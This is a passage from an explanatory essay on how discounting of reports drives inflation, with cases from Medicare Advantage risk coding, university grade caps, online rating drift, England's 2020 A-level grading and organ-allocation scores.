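| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When *λ* is 3, the score mostly reflects polish, and the agent rightly gives it little weight. If the town redesigns the form and reduces *λ* to 1, the reward for polishing an application rises by two-thirds, entirely because the agent trusts the score more. The reward starts to fall only if *λ* drops below 1. If the agent committed to crediting 0.10 hours per point, the redesign would cut the reward for polish from 0.30 to 0.10 hours, but the agent would then be wasting much of the better information.

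Gans and Kominers find that the problem never arises when evaluations decide who gets a fixed number of places. A hospital that treats the 50 highest-scoring patients on its list treats 50 whether or not it trusts the scores, so greater trust cannot increase the reward for gaming. A patient's incentive to polish depends on how far a little extra polish moves them relative to everyone else. In the example, this movement shrinks steadily as polish counts for less (last column).

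More gaming isn't always harmful in their model either. It can improve the match between people and opportunities, depending on how steeply the prizes rise from one position to the next, and removing gaming completely can make the match worse.

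## A uniform cut in practice: illness scores in Medicare Advantage

Since 2010, the US government has applied a uniform discount to what private insurers report about their members' illnesses. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private plan a monthly sum to cover each member's care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55% of eligible people chose a private plan in 2025 and that the government will pay these plans about $615 billion in 2026.

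Plans receive more for sicker members. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each member a risk score, where 1.0 is average expected spending. The score depends on the diagnoses the plan submits and on facts such as age and sex. The plan is the reporter, CMS is the receiver, and the reported need is the cost of care that the diagnoses predict.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for an average member and $10,943 for him. If the plan searches his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, it gets $12,911 for him, which is 18% more.

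The extra diagnosis may well be true. Traditional Medicare mostly pays for procedures, so doctors there have little reason to list every condition a patient has. CMS uses these incomplete lists to set how much each diagnosis adds to the score. The cost of treating unlisted conditions is attributed to the listed ones, so each diagnosis adds too much when a plan lists everything. A plan can therefore overstate its members' expected costs by submitting only true diagnoses. MedPAC measures the excess as the percentage by which plan members' scores exceed those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It attributes the excess to fuller recording, fraud and other causes that it often cannot separate.

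Plans work hard to find diagnoses. They review medical charts and conduct health risk assessments, sometimes in members' homes. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses supported only by these two methods brought plans about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the excess coding. Some plans also pay doctors for each diagnosis code they submit.

### A fixed cut and rising scores

Since 2010, Congress has required CMS to reduce plans' risk scores to offset this heavier coding. From 2010 to 2013, CMS applied a 3.41% cut to every score. The law then set a minimum cut of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to about 5.9% in 2018 and has stayed there. CMS may cut more than the minimum but never has. The discount factor is therefore 0.941 for every plan, no matter how heavily it codes.

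| Year | Cut to all scores | Excess coding before the cut | Excess left after the cut | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.9% | 10% | 3% | $7 billion |
| 2020 | 5.9% | 12% | 5% | $13 billion |
| 2022 | 5.9% | 17% | 10% | $33 billion |
| 2023 | 5.9% | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 5.9% | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 5.9% | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

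In MedPAC's estimates, rounded here, excess coding rose from 10% to 17% between 2018 and 2023 while the factor stayed the same. This differs from the spiral in the town, where reports kept growing because the agent kept lowering its factor. A plan that only wanted to offset a 5.9% cut would have to raise its scores once, by 6.3%. By 2023 the average plan had gone well beyond that, much as Quebec drivers padded their claims by more than the deductible. Competition for members and better ways of finding diagnoses could explain the continued growth, but an unchanging discount cannot explain it alone.

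The receiver's side of the loop did not operate either, since CMS did not respond to heavier coding with a deeper cut. It kept to its discount, as Frankel and Kartik recommend, but the discount was too small to discourage heavier coding. In 2022 a diagnosis of vascular disease was worth $3,620 a year before the 5.9% cut and about $3,400 after it, so plans still had a good reason to look for the disease.

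### Plans that code less

A uniform cut would be fair if all plans coded equally heavily. In 2024, coding at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. MedPAC found that about half of all insurers, covering 16% of members, lost more from the cut than they had gained from any extra coding. The other half, with 84% of members, still had a net gain.

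MedPAC therefore objects to simply making the cut deeper. It calculates that CMS would have had to cut scores by 9.3% in 2026 to remove the whole excess. The figure is below 10% because the cut applies to the inflated score. The table shows what each cut does to plans whose members would all score 100 under traditional Medicare's coding. The first and last rows roughly match the extremes among the ten largest insurers.

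| How the plan codes | Score before any cut | After a 5.9% cut | After a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% below traditional Medicare | 92 | 86.6 | 83.4 |
| Same as traditional Medicare | 100 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| 10% above | 110 | 103.5 | 99.8 |
| 20% above | 120 | 112.9 | 108.8 |

The deeper cut gets the average about right, but it still leaves the heaviest coder with almost 9% too much and takes a further 3.4 points from the plan that codes like traditional Medicare. Under either cut, the heaviest coder's score is 30% higher than the lightest coder's, because a proportional discount doesn't change the ratio between two scores. MedPAC argues that a fairer policy would reduce scores most for the plans that code most heavily, which means basing each plan's discount on its own record.

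Plans that code lightly also find it harder to attract members. In an example from MedPAC, two plans cover the same people at the same cost of $900 per member a month. Each plan keeps 65% of the gap between its cost and a government ceiling that rises with its members' average risk score, and spends the money mainly on extra benefits. A plan that codes its members at an average of 0.97 has $15 a month to spend on each of them, and one that codes the same people at 1.03 has $52. That is more than the $49 available to a plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97.

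At a meeting covered by Healthcare Dive (2026), Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner and the chief medical officer of a dementia care company, said of heavy coding, "You have to do it as a plan in order to be competitive." This is one commissioner's judgement, and it concerns pressure from rivals more than from the cut. A plan that codes lightly would be at a disadvantage to one that codes heavily even if CMS cut nothing. The cut adds a separate reason to code more, because it lowers the scores even of plans that have not exaggerated.

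However, light coders may not end up short of money the way Ana does when the agent discounts a true report. People who choose private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before any extra coding. MedPAC projects that this will add about 11% to payments in 2026. A light coder with typical members could therefore lose 5.9% and still receive more than traditional Medicare would have spent on them, though it would be less profitable than its rivals.

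MedPAC's review of the research on coding cites no study that isolates how low-coding plans responded to the cut. Without such a study, Medicare Advantage shows that a uniform discount gives honest reporters an incentive to inflate, but not whether they act on it. That would be hard to settle with payment records alone, because every plan faced the same cut at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The minimum cut also rose between 2014 and 2018, and for part of that time CMS was phasing in a new way of scoring diagnoses.

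Some plans have not caught up, even after 14 years of cuts. They may report literally, or lack the staff and software to find more diagnoses. Others may have members who are healthier than their age, sex and circumstances would suggest, which MedPAC's method counts as lighter coding.

### Removing the diagnoses that plans inflate most

CMS has had more success changing which diagnoses count. Version 28 (V28) of its risk model removed or limited the value of diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. CMS applied it to a third of payments in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and all of them in 2026.

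CMS removed the diagnosis of angina, for example. MedPAC had found that the heaviest-coding fifth of plan contracts recorded it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Plans were also much more likely to record diabetes with complications, and less likely to record it without them. CMS has in effect pooled these reports itself by giving three categories of diabetes the same value. A plan now gains nothing by reporting a more serious form, but it also gets nothing extra when its members really do have complications.

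To measure the effect, MedPAC compared scores for 2024 under the old model and V28. Excess coding was about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. Unlike the uniform cut, the change mostly affected heavy coders:

| Insurer's excess coding under the old model | Share of members | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | 0.2% | +0.3 |
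| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

The third row is an exception, since insurers that coded only slightly above traditional Medicare lost more than those that coded 10 to 15% above it. At the meeting that Healthcare Dive covered, several commissioners worried that V28 was unfair to plans that follow the rules, and one, Tamara Konetzka, called it a "very blunt tool". The exception gives their concern some support. V28 acts on diagnoses, and insurers can reach similar totals with different diagnoses. Three insurers with excess coding of between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old model ended up at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

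The improvement may not last. The comparison uses the first year of V28 scores, so plans had little time to adapt. When CMS phased in an earlier model that also removed heavily coded diagnoses, MedPAC saw coding grow faster between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC does not explicitly allow for a similar response in its projections for 2025 and 2026. It also assumes that excess coding would otherwise grow by 0.7 percentage points a year, a figure based on a single year's change. In 2025, it had assumed 1.6 points.

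Members seem to have borne only a small part of the cost of V28 so far. KFF cites an analysis of the first two years, which found that insurers cut benefits or raised members' costs by an amount equal to 17% to 24% of the expected reduction in payments.

### Chart reviews without a visit

Plans can add diagnoses from a chart review without identifying the appointment or hospital stay they came from. CMS will stop counting diagnoses from these "unlinked" reviews in 2027, according to its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). It made an exception for members who were with a different private insurer the year before, because their new plan may be unable to link diagnoses to the old plan's records.

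CMS expects the policy to reduce payments by 1.5%, but plans may be able to avoid much of this by supplying the missing links. In a letter to the agency, MedPAC (2026) reported that 80% of unlinked reviews in 2023 had a matching record of care for the same person on the same dates. CMS could not match about 85% of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews it examined from the same year, but it also required the billing provider to match, which probably explains much of the difference. If MedPAC is right about how easily plans can link their reviews, the rule will do more to improve the records than to lower the scores.

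Even full compliance would leave most diagnoses from chart reviews in place. KFF found that linked reviews supplied about two-thirds of them in 2022. MedPAC has suggested that CMS consider excluding linked reviews too, since traditional Medicare has no equivalent.

CMS also kept the uniform cut at 5.9% for 2027, although several organisations had asked for a tiered cut, and it dropped its plan to update V28 with newer data. Patil and Schmidt observe that the agency often softens or delays policies that would reduce payments, particularly when the industry objects. Reporters in the models discussed earlier respond to the receiver's rule, but insurers can also lobby to change it.

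### How much excess is left

MedPAC, CMS and the insurers disagree about whether the 5.9% cut that CMS applies is enough. CMS says its analysis found the minimum cut, "applied uniformly", sufficient for 2027, but it gives no estimate of excess coding with that finding. When CMS reached the same conclusion for 2026, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, treated it as a rejection of MedPAC's figures in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025).

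That infers a lot from a short statement. CMS had also called the minimum cut sufficient for 2023, according to *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022), a fact sheet from the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for the programme. MedPAC now estimates excess coding in that year at 17%, almost three times what the cut would offset.

KFF reports a more specific estimate published by CMS staff, who calculated that if V28 had applied in 2022, plans' scores would have been 1.5 to 2.0% too high after the 5.9% cut. This is lower than MedPAC's 4% for 2026, but KFF considers the two estimates consistent because they are four years apart and excess coding tends to grow over time. The CMS estimate also suggests that the minimum cut would have been slightly too small even under V28.

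Other objections concern MedPAC's method. Brian Miller, one of its commissioners, told the meeting that relying on people who switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan produces a "narrow and biased sample", according to Healthcare Dive. He agreed that some plans receive too much but disputed the estimated amount. His criticism applies mainly to MedPAC's estimate of the saving from members who cost less than their scores predict, rather than to its estimate for coding. For coding, MedPAC compares the scores of people in private plans with those of people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status.

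That method assumes that the two groups are equally ill on average. MedPAC tested the assumption by adding other characteristics, and the result changed little. It also cites recent studies that used other methods and produced slightly higher overall estimates. One, by Oseran and colleagues, used laboratory data and medical records. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease were not. But in the plans' payment data, obesity was recorded 96% more often than in traditional Medicare.

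Better Medicare Alliance (2026) objects that MedPAC's comparison leaves out the extra benefits and financial protection that private plans offer. These may be a good reason to spend more on the plans, but they don't affect how far the plans' risk scores overstate illness.

Some of those who wrote to CMS argued, more relevantly, that V28 had already narrowed the gap and that further reductions could go too far. If the staff estimate is right and scores were 1.5 to 2.0% too high after a 5.9% cut, raising the cut to 9.3% would leave the average plan's scores about 2% too low, and the scores of plans that code like traditional Medicare more than 9% too low.

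## Grades and ratings

The discount on grades is usually informal, unlike the one Medicare publishes for risk scores. Employers and admissions officers assume that a B means less than it used to, so a strict grader who keeps giving honest Bs harms the students who receive them.

Suppose that equal numbers of students do excellent, good and fair work, which deserves an A (4 points), a B (3 points) and a C (2 points) respectively. Four graders in five are lenient and raise every grade by one step where the scale allows. The fifth is strict. An employer cannot tell which kind of grader a student had.

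| Grade | Work that receives it | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | All excellent work, and good work marked by lenient graders | 3.6 |
| B | Fair work marked by lenient graders, and good work marked by strict ones | 2.2 |
| C | Fair work marked by strict graders | 2.0 |

An employer who sees an honest B for a student's good work rates the student 2.2, but would rate the same student 3.6 after seeing an A. The student's true rating is 3, so the false grade brings the employer's estimate closer to the truth. A strict grader who only wants employers to judge the student correctly therefore has a reason to inflate.

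The grader is the reporter, the employer is the receiver, and the job replaces the hours of help. But the grader reports on someone else, so the discount falls on the student, who didn't choose the report. The grader's reasons to inflate are indirect, such as sympathy, fear of complaints or a wish for good course evaluations. The scale also has a maximum, so if a strict grader's excellent student looks like a 3.6 to employers instead of a 4, the grader can't correct this by giving a higher grade.

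Strict graders seem to respond when they learn how others grade. *Information and Inflation* examined Occidental College, a private college in California, which began telling instructors the average grades across campus each semester. Grades in courses that had been below average then rose by 0.08 points more than grades in courses that had been above it, though not in the sciences. This is close to how an honest grader would respond to expecting a discount, but the instructors may have wanted to protect their students or to avoid standing out.

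### Why schools inflate when employers know it

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) argues that a school may inflate its grades even if employers fully understand why. The school knows how good its students are. Employers see how many As it gives but not how many students deserve them, so a large number of As could mean easy grading or an unusually strong class.

Suppose a school has 100 students. One year in three is strong, with 60 good students, and the other years are ordinary, with 30. A good student is worth 100 to employers and a weaker one 60, and employers pay each student what they expect that student to be worth. The school wants high pay for all its students but gives three times as much weight to the good ones, perhaps because successful graduates donate more.

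If employers trusted the school to grade honestly, they would pay every student with an A 100. In an ordinary year the school could then give 60 As, which would raise the pay of 30 weaker students by 40 each without lowering the pay of the good students. Honest grading is therefore not an equilibrium. But if the school inflated grades in every ordinary year, students with an A would earn only about 87, and the loss to good students would outweigh the gain to weaker ones.

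In equilibrium the school inflates in half of its ordinary years. When employers see 60 As, they think it equally likely that the year is strong or that the school is inflating, so they pay 90 for an A. Inflating costs 30 good students 10 each, which the school counts as a loss of 900, and raises the pay of 30 weaker students by 30 each, a gain of 900.

The school gains nothing from this overall. It does equally well in ordinary years whether it inflates or not, but in strong years 60 students who deserve their As earn 90 instead of 100. The school would prefer to commit to honest grading, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept its word. Chan and colleagues (2007) add in the published version that inflation makes employers worse at matching people to jobs.

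A good reputation makes inflation worse, because employers find a large number of As more believable. If half of this school's years were strong, it would inflate in every ordinary year. Penalties for lying reduce inflation. Chan and colleagues suggest that employers can more easily expose an undeserved A in physics than in sociology, which may be why science departments tend to grade more strictly.

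Inflation can also spread between schools. If strong years tend to coincide, employers who see many As at one school will check whether other schools are giving many too. Suppose two schools have the same kind of year nine times out of ten, strong and ordinary years are equally common, and the first school inflates in 30% of its ordinary years. If the second school never inflates, employers will on average put the chance that the first had a strong year at 34% when it inflates. If the second inflates in half of its ordinary years, this rises to 59%, because the first school's high grades less often stand out from the second's. The second school's inflation also makes employers more suspicious when both schools give many As, but this effect is smaller.

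Each school's inflation therefore gives the other a reason to inflate more, until both settle at a higher level. Chan and colleagues note that a single change at one school could set off a series of increases that looks like a long-term trend. But having more schools reduces inflation in their model, because employers have more grades to compare. In *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, Yang and Yip (2003) offer a simpler explanation for why inflation spreads, which is that a university benefits from giving good grades to weak students and ignores the damage this does to the value of good grades elsewhere.

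A column on VoxEU argues that grade inflation need not do harm overall, because schools that are free to grade strategically also invest more in teaching. Employers can then be better off than they would be with fully informative grades. This depends on how strongly schools and students respond, and it does not help students whose B is honest.

### Ratings that drift towards five stars

Online ratings give researchers a second opinion from the same rater, which grades usually lack. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for tasks such as programming and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces for which the researchers obtained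 data.

To check whether workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues first used employers' answers to a private question, added by the marketplace, about whether they would hire the worker again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no employers gave a good private answer and a poor public rating. The marketplace later replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following nine months, private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

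The written reviews cover a longer period. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the text of the later reviews. By this estimate, lower standards account for about two-thirds of the rise. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at no less than 35 to 45%, so the figure is uncertain. If reviewers' language has also become more generous, both estimates are too low. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

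Filippas and colleagues also found that changes in the mix of employers, workers and tasks could not explain the rise. Employers could not have been trading good ratings with workers either, because neither side saw the other's rating before submitting its own.

That left two motives, fear of an angry worker and reluctance to harm one. In March 2015 the marketplace began publishing the formerly private scores, but only as averages updated after every five new scores, so that workers could not tell who had given which. Employers who feared only retaliation from the worker they rated therefore had no reason to become less candid. Yet scores began rising immediately, while the tone of written reviews changed little. This suggests that many employers did not want to damage someone's prospects, although some may have feared a more general backlash.

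As fives become normal, a four does more harm, so raters have more reason to avoid giving one. Filippas and colleagues use this to explain why ratings keep rising, but their formal model has only two ratings, good and bad, and in it the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as inflation spreads. Suppose half of the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the rest at 20%, and pay equals a worker's expected success rate. If every employer rates honestly, a worker with a good rating earns 0.68 and one with a bad rating earns 0.32, a difference of 0.36. If hardly anyone gives bad ratings, a good rating reveals almost nothing and the worker earns about 0.50, while a bad rating still earns 0.32, so the difference falls to 0.18. Inflation therefore slows and levels off, much as it did in practice. With only two ratings, the model leaves out the honest four, the rating most like a strict grader's B.

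### England's A-levels in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18 to qualify for university. When the government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved if teaching had continued (Ofqual, *Executive summary*, 2020).

Teachers who are asked for each student's most likely grade can answer honestly and still predict too many high grades. Imagine ten students who each have a 40% chance of an A, a 35% chance of a B and a 25% chance of a C. The most likely grade for each is an A, so an honest teacher predicts ten As, but on average only four students would get one.

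Ofqual expected teachers' predictions to be too high and adjusted them with a statistical model. For larger classes, the model set the spread of grades from the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades according to the teachers' ranking of the students. It lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.3%, according to the education magazine Tes (2020). Teachers had given an A or A* in 37.7% of cases, and the model cut this to 27.6%. In 2019, 25.2% of grades were an A or A*, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), so the adjusted national results looked plausible.

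But the national total could be plausible while the grades at individual schools were wrong. If a school that had never had an A* in physics now had a brilliant physicist, the model could lower an accurate prediction just as it would an inflated one. In larger classes the model ignored the grades teachers had predicted, so they could not prevent this by being careful and would have gained nothing by exaggerating. Ofqual had removed the incentive to exaggerate by discarding much of what honest teachers knew. Nobody can say how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the students never sat the exams.

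Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the markdown was similar across socio-economic groups, although many people had feared it would fall mainly on poorer students. It was larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

Four days after publishing the results, the government gave in to public anger. Each student's final grade became the higher of the teacher's prediction and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* reports that about two-thirds of students had at least one A-level raised.

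This helped students whose teachers had honestly predicted better results than the model allowed, but it also let generous predictions stand. Students whose teachers had been cautious gained nothing and had to compete for university places with students whose grades had gone up. The first version had also hurt honest schools, by treating them as if they had exaggerated.

The government cancelled exams again in 2021 and let teachers' grades stand without a statistical markdown. The share of A and A* grades rose again, to nearly 45% across the UK. Teachers may have learned from the reversal that cautious grading would hurt their students. But they were also grading work that students had produced, rather than predicting exam results, so the rise does not show how much they exaggerated.

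### Publishing the average at Cornell

If readers discount a B because they do not know how strict the course was, a university could publish information about the course's grading. In 1996 Cornell's faculty voted to publish each course's median grade online and to print it on transcripts. *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007) reports that the online list came first and that the university planned to add medians to transcripts only for students entering in 2008. For years, students could easily look up the medians, but employers did not see them on transcripts.

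Visits to Cornell's website of median grades rose when students were choosing courses. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman concluded that publishing the medians led students to pick leniently graded courses that they would otherwise have avoided. Cornell's faculty ended online publication in 2011, and The Cornell Daily Sun's *University Eliminates Median Grade Reports* (2011) reports that the resolution cited this research. The measured harm was a shift in enrolment away from strictly graded courses, while any benefit to employers could come only after the medians appeared on transcripts.

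Chan and colleagues doubt that averages alone can solve the problem. In their model, employers see how many As a school gives, but the school still inflates grades because a high average might mean that its students are good. In *Putting grades in context*, Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman use a model to show that such policies can even make some transcripts less informative by changing which courses students take.

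### Capping the average at Wellesley

Wellesley, a women's college, decided in 2004 that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or B+. Instructors could justify exceptions in writing. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared departments that had to lower their grades with departments that already complied, most of which were in the sciences.

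Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to the others, and students became 14 percentage points less likely to get a straight A. Instructors mainly spread out the top grades and didn't give many more very low ones, so a transcript showed more about how students in the same course differed. Comparisons between departments also became somewhat fairer, although the affected departments still gave higher grades than the others.

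Unlike the uniform cut to Medicare scores, the policy did not further discount grades from departments that had always been strict. It did affect some students more than others. Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by 0.30 for students with the lowest verbal test scores. Butcher and colleagues suggest that generous grading had hidden existing gaps in achievement. A student who had barely earned an A-minus was more likely to receive a lower grade under the policy than one at the top of the class.

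As a result of complying, the departments also lost about 30% of their majors, and the share of student evaluations that did not recommend the instructor rose from about 5% to just over 7%, according to a summary by Ju. Economics, which already graded strictly, gained students from other social sciences, as Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation* (2014) notes. Some of this movement may have been desirable, if high grades had been drawing students into departments they would not otherwise have chosen.

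### Princeton acts alone

In 2004 Princeton also adopted targets, asking departments to give no more than 35% of their grades in the A range. It dropped them a decade later after criticism that they disadvantaged its students in applying for jobs and graduate school, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026). By 2024–25, 66.7% of Princeton's grades were in the A range.

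The complaint is the strict grader's problem applied to a whole university. Targets can make a Princeton A more informative to someone who knows about them, but an employer who doesn't may compare a Princeton B with another university's A. The complaint doesn't establish how many students lost jobs or places, but it was enough to end the policy, and the information the targets might have provided was lost.

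A fixed limit on As can hurt good students even when employers understand it. If the school in the earlier example always gave 30 As, the students who got them would each earn 100, but in strong years 30 good students would get Bs worth only about 66. By its own weighting, the school would do slightly worse than if it went on inflating. It might therefore reject the limit even if it could credibly promise to keep it.

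### Harvard's limit on As

Harvard's undergraduate dean, Amanda Claybaugh, reported in October 2025 that the share of As among undergraduate grades had risen from 24% in 2005 to 40% in 2015 and 60% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Harvard faculty take aim at grade inflation by capping ‘A’ grades*. According to Reason's summary of the report, one cause was that professors did not want to seem more demanding than their colleagues. This fits the idea that each grader's leniency puts pressure on others to be lenient too.

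In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit As in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four. The limit takes effect in autumn 2027, and the faculty will review it after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against letting courses opt out. They also voted to award internal honours by average percentile rank instead of grade point average. The ranks will not appear on transcripts, according to College News' *Harvard Faculty Votes to Cap A’s, Tackles Grade Inflation Crisis*, so employers will not see what may be the most informative of the new measures.

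The four extra As make the limit much looser in small courses. A class of 10 can have six As, or 60%, which matches Harvard's recent average, while a class of 200 can have only 44, or 22%. There is no limit on A-minuses, so many students who would all have received an A may now all receive an A-minus. Readers would learn more about who was at the top of a large class and little more about everyone else.

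The policy has no measured effects yet, but Claybaugh has urged faculty to follow it early. Some performance classes are already adopting more concrete criteria or considering dropping letter grades, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Clearer criteria could make grades more informative, but a course without letter grades would not be subject to the limit and would give employers less information.

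Rinard (2026) writes in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of As in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year, and that grades would have become meaningless if this had continued. She is redesigning the exams for her course on happiness so that all truly excellent work can still get at least an A-minus. Whether this protects her students depends on how employers come to interpret an A-minus.

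Students in selective courses may have the most to lose from a grade cap. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that the cap imposes a common distribution of grades rather than a common standard. In an advanced course such as Mathematics 55, which attracts exceptionally well-prepared students, many may do work that would earn an A anywhere else at Harvard, but an employer who does not know the course will see only the A-minus.

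## Triage scores and rationed orders

Doctors who describe a patient's illness to an insurer are in much the same position as teachers who grade a student, because the result affects someone else. In *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, Wynia and colleagues (2000) asked 720 practising American physicians whether they had manipulated an insurer's rules in the past year to get a patient coverage for care they considered necessary, and 39% said they had. The most common method was exaggerating the severity of a condition so that the patient could stay in hospital longer, which 28% had done, according to Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*. Others were changing an official diagnosis (24%) and recording signs or symptoms that the patient did not have (10%). These figures add up to more than 39%, so many of the doctors must have used more than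 one method.

Doctors and hospitals may earn more from a longer stay, but these doctors resemble Ana more than the Quebec drivers because they wanted care they thought the patient needed. They also faced a yes-or-no decision instead of a markdown. Suppose an insurer pays for another night in hospital only if the doctor rates the illness at 7 or more out of 10. A doctor who thinks a patient at 5 also needs the night will write 7 and has no reason to write 8. The insurer can't tell a 5 from a 7. If it raises the minimum to 8, doctors whose patients are at 7 have to exaggerate too, or see their patients sent home.

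Some of the answers fit this account. Among the doctors who used these tactics, 54% did so more often than five years earlier, and 37% of all the doctors said patients at least sometimes asked them to deceive insurers, according to California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS: One-Third Lie to Insurers to Help Patients*. Frequent users were more likely to feel pressed for time and to have many patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, according to Relias Media's *Reports From The Field*. They were also more likely to believe that good care requires gaming the system, though they may have adopted that belief later to justify the habit. Wynia and colleagues expected tighter restrictions to lead to more manipulation, but a single survey cannot test that, and this one did not measure how insurers responded to exaggerated records.

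### Blood tests and exception points

Before February 2002, American transplant centres ranked patients waiting for a liver using a score that partly depended on a doctor's judgement of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, write that manipulation of this score led to inappropriate use of organs. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score replaced it. MELD uses three blood measurements that a doctor can't raise by choosing stronger words: creatinine, bilirubin and a measure of how slowly the blood clots. Doubling a patient's creatinine adds 6.6 points, doubling bilirubin adds 2.6 and doubling the clotting measure adds 7.8, according to the formula in *Impact of MELD Allocation System*.

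However, the blood tests miss some patients in serious danger. People with liver cancer may have a liver that still works fairly well, but their tumour may grow beyond treatment. They receive *exception points*, which raise their scores so they can compete with patients whose livers are failing.

Exception points can raise the score that other patients need for a transplant. Suppose a region has five livers and ten patients, with scores of 12, 14, 16 and so on up to 30. The top five get transplants, and their median score is 26. Three cancer patients then join the list with exception scores of 29. The livers now go to patients with scores of 30, 29, 29, 29 and 28, so the median rises to 29, although nobody has become sicker. The patient with a score of 26 would have received a liver before but now has to wait, which gives that patient's doctor a reason to look for an exception too.

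*Fair is fair* reports that the median MELD score rose in this way, increasing steadily across American regions, and that cancer patients with exceptions did better than other patients. A study of almost 79,000 patients between 2005 and 2012 found that the regions with the least scarcity had the highest share of waiting patients with exception points. This contradicts some people's claim that doctors sought exceptions mostly where livers were scarcest, as one would expect if shortage drove them to exaggerate. Perhaps doctors in the regions with the least scarcity put more cancer patients on the list because those patients had a better chance of a transplant there.

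Most of this inflation probably came from the allocation system giving real tumours too many points, rather than from false reports. CMS similarly gave too much weight to some true diagnoses. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma* examines a rule that sets a cancer patient's score three points below the median score at transplant, however far scores rise. According to its full title, the rule reduced deaths among waiting patients who did not have liver cancer.

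### Heart patients after the 2018 reform

The American system for allocating hearts changed on 18 October 2018. The old system sorted adults into three tiers, with most of them in the top one. The new system has six tiers and bases priority more heavily on the treatment a patient is receiving. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, stable patients with an implanted pump, who can live at home, moved down. Patients moved up if they were on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, or on a balloon pump, which doctors insert into the aorta to help the heart. Among waiting patients, use of implanted pumps then fell, while use of ECMO and balloon pumps rose.

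*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the reform:

| | July 2014 to July 2018 | January 2019 to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| On drugs that strengthen the heartbeat | 39% | 47% |
| With high blood pressure in the lungs | 65% | 67% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Mortality on the waiting list | 19% | 7% |
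| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

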